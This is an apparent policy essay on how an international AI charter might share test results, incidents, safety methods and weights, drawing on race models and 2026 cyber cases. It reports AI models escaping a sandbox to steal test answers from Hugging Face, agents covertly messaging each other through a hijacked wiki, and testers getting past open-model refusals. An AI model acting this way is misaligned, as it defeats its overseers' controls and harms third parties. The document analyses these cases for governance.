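The July 2026 breach that Arnold and Llerena analyse was a difficult case for these laws. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet connection. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. No one appears to have instructed them to do this.

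The state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a "critical safety incident", and three of those categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the episode also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the developer may not know whether it does without an investigation, and that a report should prompt that investigation.

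OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it was unclear whether it had to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission reads it to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading does not bind a court. The Act's duties also generally apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. A second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July while the incident was under way, which probably gave the EU its clearest basis for requiring a report.

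A charter could use any of four triggers, and each would miss some progress.

Training compute is the simplest test, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. The European safety chapter was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, yet it mentions estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Compute can also be too narrow a test. The Institute for Law & AI expects better algorithms to produce models below 10²⁶ FLOP that outperform today's best models, and public data does not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above or below that line. A discovery that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold could therefore exempt a model from the law, even though it might be the most important progress of the year.

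A capability score measures something closer to what governments care about, but only if the testers get the model to try. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its Mythos Preview model to improve on the best attacks on AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model refused the task as impossible. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible" and need prompting. With a few more such messages, the model found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first session would have recorded a failure. Developers may also test less thoroughly if a high score brings legal duties.

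A duty triggered by a dangerous finding does not depend on a threshold, but it does depend on somebody noticing the danger. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German website for two months in 2026 and filled it with about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied. This kind of duty would also miss progress that looks harmless, such as a cheaper way to train models.

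The last option is to count the reporting deadline from when a company begins using a model internally. Developers are likely to be the first to use their best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, and Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. If the deadline runs from release instead, a company can use the model for its own research for months without governments knowing about it. But "use" is hard to define for a model that is still in training, and a new algorithm may exist for some time before anyone trains a large model with it. California's quarterly summaries also cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, so a company can report less by investigating less.

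The Institute for Law & AI suggests applying the incident-reporting duty to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model must report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those in training. This seems the best available fix. Compute would still be used to identify which companies to watch, which works fairly well, but not which of their models matter. A newcomer that reached the frontier with little compute would still escape the duty.

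### Trade secrets

Companies will object that their methods are valuable because competitors don't have them. This is a strong objection to publishing the methods or disclosing them to rivals, since a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes generally known. It is much weaker when the information goes to a regulator that must keep it confidential. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish between public disclosure and confidential disclosure to regulators. Companies can then cite reverse engineering, a reasonable concern about public disclosure, to resist giving information to officials.

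Existing laws try to protect secrets. Under the AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. California lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state also exempts incident reports from public records requests.

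These protections would be less reassuring under an international charter. An American company may trust a Californian agency with a description of its next architecture but still fear that a Chinese agency would pass it to a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese company would have the same fear about an American agency. Confidentiality rules only help if the company believes that the foreign regulator will follow them, and it would have little chance of discovering a breach. This is a good reason to share across borders only information that a rival could not use to build anything, such as test results and incident summaries.

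### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica had helped develop it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers wanted HAWK to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

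HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way of finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether such a method was within reach. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing and occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's published code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removed much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com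 reported in September 2026.

A sharing duty would have applied very differently to each of the six things:

- **Test results:** Anthropic would have had to report that a model could do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. This was the real news about AI, and a government could have used it without seeing the attack.
- **Incident reports:** There was probably nothing to report. No model escaped, nobody was hurt, and no deployed product used HAWK.
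- **Safety methods:** The duty would have covered any safeguards that stop customers from using such a model against ciphers in everyday use. Anthropic's account does not describe any.
- **Algorithmic advances:** Anthropic published the attack, which is an advance in cryptography. A duty to share progress in AI would have covered something else, the methods used to train Mythos Preview.
- **Access:** Designers of other schemes could have tested their own work with the model. Anthropic says it has begun auditing some schemes itself.
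- **Weights:** Any recipient could have searched for weaknesses in ciphers that banks and armies rely on, with nobody watching.

Existing law would have required little of this. None of California's four incident categories fits the case. A quarterly summary might have mentioned the model's abilities if Anthropic had assessed them as a catastrophic risk. In Europe, the finding could have belonged in a model report, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes Mythos as unreleased at the time, so a report was probably not due. No AI law discussed here would have required Anthropic to tell HAWK's designers, who needed the information most. Anthropic told them in June because it followed responsible disclosure, the custom among security researchers of warning the people affected before telling the public. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners,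 and mentions no other government.

The designers therefore had between four and eight weeks' notice. It is harder to say when a legal deadline should have expired. The HAWK attack was easy to check because researchers could run it from start to finish. The AES attack took the model about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify. Under a 72-hour deadline that began at discovery, the company would have had to report the AES attack before anyone could confirm it, and regulators would soon collect many false alarms. If the deadline began at verification, a company could delay it by checking slowly.

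HAWK was an easy case because nobody depended on it. Anthropic itself asks what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw with immediate real-world effects. If a charter required prompt disclosure of such a flaw to every party, each government could read the others' messages until the flaw was fixed. If the country that found the flaw kept it to itself, only that country's government could do so.

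A clause based on this case might set out an agreed list of capabilities and require a developer to notify its national authority within perhaps 15 days of confirming that one of its models has any of them, even if the model has not been released. The authority would tell the other parties about the capability without giving them the method. The method would go first to the people who can repair the damage, and to everyone else after a fixed period. The clause would not cover training algorithms or weights, so a country that joined in the hope of catching up would gain very little from it.

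## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

A government that reports a new capability to other countries also tells them roughly how far its developers have got. That could calm a rival that feared it was losing, or alarm one that thought it was winning. Researchers have used game theory to work out what each competitor would do, given how its rivals would respond. They reach different conclusions about whether openness helps, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much luck decides the race and whether the competitors can stop.

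### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

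A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

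s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or more simply s > Δ/e.

So a leader that wants to stay ahead can have a safety level of at most Δ/e, unless its lead is large enough to keep even with complete safety. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8. With e = 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team's safety. The leader would like to be more careful, but the follower would take advantage. A dead heat is the worst case, because neither team can take any precautions without falling behind.

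### Secrecy and ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues compare this open race with a secret one, in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. The last case is less odd than it sounds, since early researchers often cannot tell which approach will work. The model picks each capability at random between 0 and µ, so a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

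| Enmity (e) and range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, openness carries twice the risk of secrecy. Suppose both teams have a capability of 2.5 out of 3. In a secret race, each team thinks it is probably ahead and takes full precautions. If they learn that they are level, each drops all precautions and disaster is certain.

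Openness makes the race safer when one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.2. In a secret race, the stronger team doesn't know how far behind its rival is, so it sets its safety at only 0.6. If it knew, it could choose complete safety.

Whether openness helps on average depends on how often races are close. An open race is dangerous when the teams are close, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ. A secret race is dangerous only when both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls faster, as 1/µ². Secrecy is therefore safer when skill matters a lot, while openness is safer when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the bottom row.

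### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a higher score improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. The leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where the gap is the difference in scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' model.

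Luck reduces the incentive to cut safety. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.5% at m = 1 and to about 65% at m = 6. Without luck, the same cut would guarantee victory. Openness makes races dangerous when they are close, so it benefits most from a larger role for luck.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, where enmity is 0.9, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them secret when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above that. Even then, publishing may not be much riskier. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% in this example, whether capabilities are published or secret.

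It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a new kind of technology and high for an improved version of an existing one. Frontier developers mostly enlarge and refine existing methods, and scaling laws help them predict what they will gain from more computing power, which suggests a fairly decisive race. But nobody knows how large a lead would be enough to "win", or whether any lead would last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, suggests that this uncertainty may be useful, because a confident frontrunner has more reason to race if it knows exactly what winning takes.

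### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union hoped that the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. But the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the "missile gap" was in its own favour, as it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

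Ignorance clearly contributed to this race, but a simple duty to report would not have helped, since Khrushchev would presumably have reported the same imaginary missiles. The United States would have needed a way to check his claims. Ignorance also explains only part of the buildup, because the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, after it had found out that it was ahead.

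Accurate news can start a race too. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik, and its first satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an open race between close rivals, the kind their model predicts is most dangerous.

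Their model also predicts that a competitor that knows it is far behind will give up and develop the technology safely, but people may not behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

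The experiment is weak evidence about governments, partly because these patterns come from exploratory analysis and the risk fell only on the player who took it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that telling a country it is losing will make it more careful.

### When the competitors can stop

None of these race models lets the competitors agree to stop, which is the aim of several of the draft treaties. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a purely theoretical model to study whether two firms could stop without a treaty. Both firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good, and development carries a constant risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the paper's main example, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, but there is a random delay before it learns that its rival has stopped.

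If each firm is sure that the other is rational, detection can be very slow and both will still stop racing eventually. In the example, continued racing leads to a disaster after one unit of time on average, but the firms always stop eventually if the average delay in detecting a stop is under 15 units. With longer delays, racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

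The results are much worse if each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops:

- **Less than about 5% confident that the rival is rational:** both firms race until disaster, however fast the news travels.
- **About 8% confident:** with an average delay above 2.3 units, the firms may stop together at once or may race forever. With a delay between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race. With a shorter delay, stopping is possible again and endless racing is no longer certain.
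- **50% confident, with an average delay of two units:** the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

In the middle case, increasing transparency at first makes the race less safe because it encourages waiting. If firms learn of each other's progress fairly quickly, each can keep developing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When both do this, neither stops. If they learn faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

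The low percentages come from an example in which disaster is close and the firms would lose everything in it, so it makes sense to gamble on even a small chance of cooperation. They are not estimates for real companies. A "rational" firm in this game also accepts that the danger is real, which is more than the word usually implies. A company that honestly thought the risk was tiny would behave exactly like the type that never stops, and this may be the more realistic worry.

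In issue 468 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown would need both regular information from companies and tools to verify it. That seems right if the tools are fast, although inspections weaken a state's own security. But a charter that began with modest transparency and little trust could fall within the range where more information makes stopping harder.

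*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms can avoid disaster by "pacing", or keeping frontier AI in step with what safety research can handle. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new models until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a good argument for starting the reporting deadline from internal use, as some existing laws partly do.

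The models disagree less than they seem to, because the competitors use the information differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use it to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, firms use it to see whether a rival is holding back. A charter that limited development would need information that shows whether countries are holding back. Under a sharing duty without that limit, countries would mostly learn where they stood in the race, which is riskier when they are close.

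### Sharing safety methods

Safety methods affect a race differently, because they let teams take precautions with less loss of speed. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose a new method halved that loss for both teams. The leader's maximum safety would double, from Δ/e to 2Δ/e. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the probability of disaster would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the same improvement as halving the enmity.

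But it matters who already has the method. If the leader invented it and kept it secret, the probability of disaster would also be 0.6. At e = 0.5, sharing it with the follower would raise the risk from zero to 0.2, because the follower could then overtake while staying fairly safe. This awkward result depends on the assumption that the loser never switches its system on.

In practice the losers would probably use their systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to let the loser's precautions affect the risk, and find that both sides then take less care, since each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This makes the case for giving a rival better safety methods much stronger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but never rules out a race entirely.

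Sharing training methods is riskier because it reduces the leader's advantage. At an enmity of e = 1, cutting that advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the probability of disaster from 0.8 to 0.9, and enmity would have to halve to bring it back to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, but they do not estimate the size of the effect. Sharing could also bring in new competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

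Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own AI. A public warning lets defenders repair the weakness, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. In an example with invented numbers, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Laboratories with the most advanced research have the most to lose from this, so in the same example they report 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for the others.

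Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches many of the defenders but not the rival. The rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report nearly a third of their findings. The safety benefit grows more than sixfold, though from a tiny base. The probability of an accident falls by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.02.

Compulsory public warnings would have a drawback in this example. When reporting is voluntary, the rival knows that the most advanced laboratories often keep quiet, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of a lead. If every laboratory had to report, a warning would be stronger evidence, and the rival would speed up every time it saw one.

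A charter clause that required parties to tell each other about every new capability, even without the method behind it, would have this drawback. Warning only the people who can repair the damage would avoid it, but other governments would then know less about what their rivals were building. If they had also agreed to slow down, they would need that information quickly.

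## Does sharing AI spread power or spread danger?

People who call for the "democratisation" of AI want different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four goals: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, distributing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in its governance.

Letting more people develop AI is the only form of sharing that clearly calls for releasing model weights, because people who want to retrain a model or study its workings often need the weights themselves. A company can offer a model worldwide over the internet without giving anyone the weights, and it can share its profits in cash. Releasing weights may even hinder shared governance, because a vote or a court ruling has little effect on how people use a model once anyone can run it on a private server.

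Seger and colleagues conclude that governance matters most, because somebody has to decide what to do when the other goals conflict. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) also argues that democratising AI requires democratic governance, and points to early experiments in public consultation such as Meta's Community Forums. A policy can serve one of these goals without serving another. Plan A, for example, would open nearly every new algorithm to everyone but leave the big decisions to two governments.

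### Why release the weights?

Many supporters of open weights worry about concentrated power. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks closed systems that "will soon mediate everyone's digital diet" are more dangerous in the short term than any misuse of open ones. A company that runs a closed model can also change it or cut off a customer.

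*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists some practical advantages of open weights. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it, since the provider cannot alter or retire it. This last advantage could matter a great deal to a government with no frontier developer of its own, because no foreign company can switch off a model that runs on the government's machines.

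Open weights also allow outside scrutiny, because some safety experiments need direct access to a model's weights. Some of AISI's own research depends on this.

Sharing AI can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

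The fairness argument is weaker than it looks, because a model is only as useful as the chips available to run it. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A country with few chips could use a downloaded model in its ministries and hospitals, but it could not run millions of copies to speed up its science or match a superpower's armed forces. A criminal may need only a few copies, so open weights may do more for small attackers than for small countries trying to resist large ones.

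### Why keep them closed?

A release is permanent, and AISI notes that afterwards the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

Retraining can often remove a model's built-in safeguards, but in AISI's tests the safeguards hardly got in the way even without retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers usually got past the refusal within a few more attempts. A security consultant told Axios that hackers in Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get round GLM-5.2's restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

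It may also take only one malicious recipient to cause a disaster. Suppose each recipient independently has a probability p of using a model to cause one. With n recipients, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack, the risk of a successful one is about 1% with ten recipients, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a single attacker is enough and nobody can stop the attack. Neither assumption holds for most crimes, but both could hold for an engineered pandemic.

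People who fear domination argue for sharing. If one government holds the only powerful model, everyone else depends on its good behaviour, whereas several governments with similar models can resist one another. Adding holders therefore reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk that somebody causes a disaster. The real disagreement seems to be over this trade-off, which depends on how much harm a small group could do with a given model. The trade-off also suggests that sharing a model among a few governments could be much less risky than releasing it to the public, though other governments would still depend on the good behaviour of those few.

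In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but finds the longer-term effects harder to judge. His central concern is that openness could intensify a race in which competitors accept a greater risk of extinction to go faster.

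Bostrom adds that the answer may depend on whose welfare counts. If openness brought useful AI sooner but made a catastrophe slightly more likely, people alive today might still gain, because many would not live to benefit from a slower approach. Future generations would lose little from a delay but everything from a catastrophe. He thinks some forms of openness are plausibly good for both groups. Sharing safety methods is probably the best candidate, given what the race models suggest.

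### Spread without sharing

Keeping weights secret does not stop a capability from spreading. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models two effects of developers learning to get more from the same amount of computing. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level on its existing budget (the performance effect).

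Suppose that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, and that a model costs $300 million to train today. If the price of computing stayed the same, another developer could train an equally capable model for about $100 million next year, $11 million in three years and a little over $1 million in five. But a leader that still spent $300 million after five years would get 243 times as much from the money as it does now, so followers would have caught up only with the leader's earlier model.

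The biggest spenders will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first. Keeping it secret delays its spread, but the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

Open-weight releases shorten that time because users do not have to train anything. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, the general capabilities of open-weight models were about three months behind those of the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026.

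In hacking, open-weight models lag closed ones by a similar or slightly longer time. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The most recent measurement is from December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concludes that the lag has stayed broadly the same since July.

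A short delay can still mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a British and American study in July in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

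### How much danger does a release add?

Supporters of open models reply that critics often blame a release for dangers that would exist anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. They found too little research to estimate it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

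*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-step method. There is now enough evidence to try it on at least one case. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked the web browser Firefox. The model used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, since a fix shows a careful reader where the flaw was.

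1. The threat is a criminal who studies a fix, works out the flaw behind it and builds a website that steals files from visitors who don't have the update yet.
2. Skilled attackers could do this before open models existed, but few people had the expertise. Anthropic says that a shortage of reverse-engineering skill used to be the main obstacle.
3. The existing defences are fast updates and some secrecy. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company, which makes Firefox, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix.
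4. The evidence of added risk is that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models can do similar work, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned 18 Firefox fixes into eight working attacks. But a company that runs a closed model can monitor and ban its users.
5. Mozilla could defend itself by delivering each fix sooner after publishing it, although some users will always be slow to install updates.
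6. The main uncertainty is how many criminals would go to the trouble. They would still have to lure people to the website, and Epoch AI ran its attacks under controlled conditions.

On this evidence, open weights add a real risk, but a well-run company can reduce it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who supports open models, revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. A wave of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", then followed. At the end of the month Lambert still largely held to the argument, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for such a costly adjustment. Two months is also a short time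 to judge a release that nobody can reverse.

There is less evidence about biology. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models tested for comparison. This is weak evidence about whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the number of questions it refuses may matter less than its knowledge of biology.

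The relatively reassuring experience with software probably doesn't carry over to biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and distributing it widely takes months at best. A five-month delay between closed and open models would give defenders much less protection against a new pathogen than against a new kind of hacking.

### More flaws than repairs

The extra time that secrecy gives defenders is useful only if they can fix flaws quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each project, many of them volunteers.

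Anthropic's public dashboard shows how the work progressed. The earlier figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| No recorded repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had repaired 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But the backlog roughly tripled, because Anthropic reported flaws faster than maintainers repaired them.

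A critical review found even fewer repairs. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, and Poireault (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Of the remaining 5,276 entries, the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, and had not yet reported the other 193.

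Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why Anthropic counts 629 repaired flaws and VulnCheck counts 217. Anthropic includes every reported flaw whose maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. VulnCheck includes only entries the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's figure seems the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. Even so, seven out of eight reported flaws had no recorded repair.

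Some of those reports were wrong, and checking false reports takes time away from fixing real flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of the ones they checked. But Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

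Well-funded teams can keep up. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The shortage is therefore mostly of people who can check and repair software, and sharing more information about flaws would not relieve it.

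Attackers have made little visible use of these discoveries so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 published flaws to Anthropic and identifies only two that attackers have exploited. This is mildly reassuring, but the details of most unrepaired flaws are still secret, so the low count does not show what would happen if those details became public.

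If a charter had required prompt disclosure to every party, each government would have had a list of more than 4,000 unrepaired weaknesses in its rivals' software by November 2026. Publishing the details after a fixed period is also risky. At least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had no recorded repair more than five months later. Some were probably duplicates or bugs that the maintainers had decided not to fix, but many presumably were not.

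Anthropic's ledger offers a partial solution. For each flaw it has not yet disclosed publicly, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. Working out the flaw from the code is impractical, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches the one in the ledger. A government could use the same method to prove later that it knew about a flaw by a certain date, without telling its rivals where to look. The method would not reveal whether the government had left other flaws off its ledger.

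### Between secrecy and release

Developers already have several ways to share some of the benefits of a powerful model without giving everyone the weights. Structured access gives them the most control. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code. Customers receive the findings but cannot use the model directly. This caution makes sense, because Anthropic had said of its earlier Mythos model that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse (quoted in Security Affairs).

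Structured access is a problem for a charter because the developer chooses the customers. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic had sorted defenders into three access tiers by October. A foreign government might reasonably object to an American company deciding which tier its hospitals belong in. The parties could agree on common criteria for access and let an international body hear appeals. But the developer's own government could still cut off the service in a crisis, when other countries might need it most.

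Another approach, used by Project Glasswing, is to give defenders a capability before anyone else gets it. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly five months, so defenders have about that long to act. Mozilla could do a lot in that time, but many open-source maintainers evidently couldn't. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security may help, though if maintainers spend them mainly on finding more flaws, the backlog of unfixed flaws will grow.

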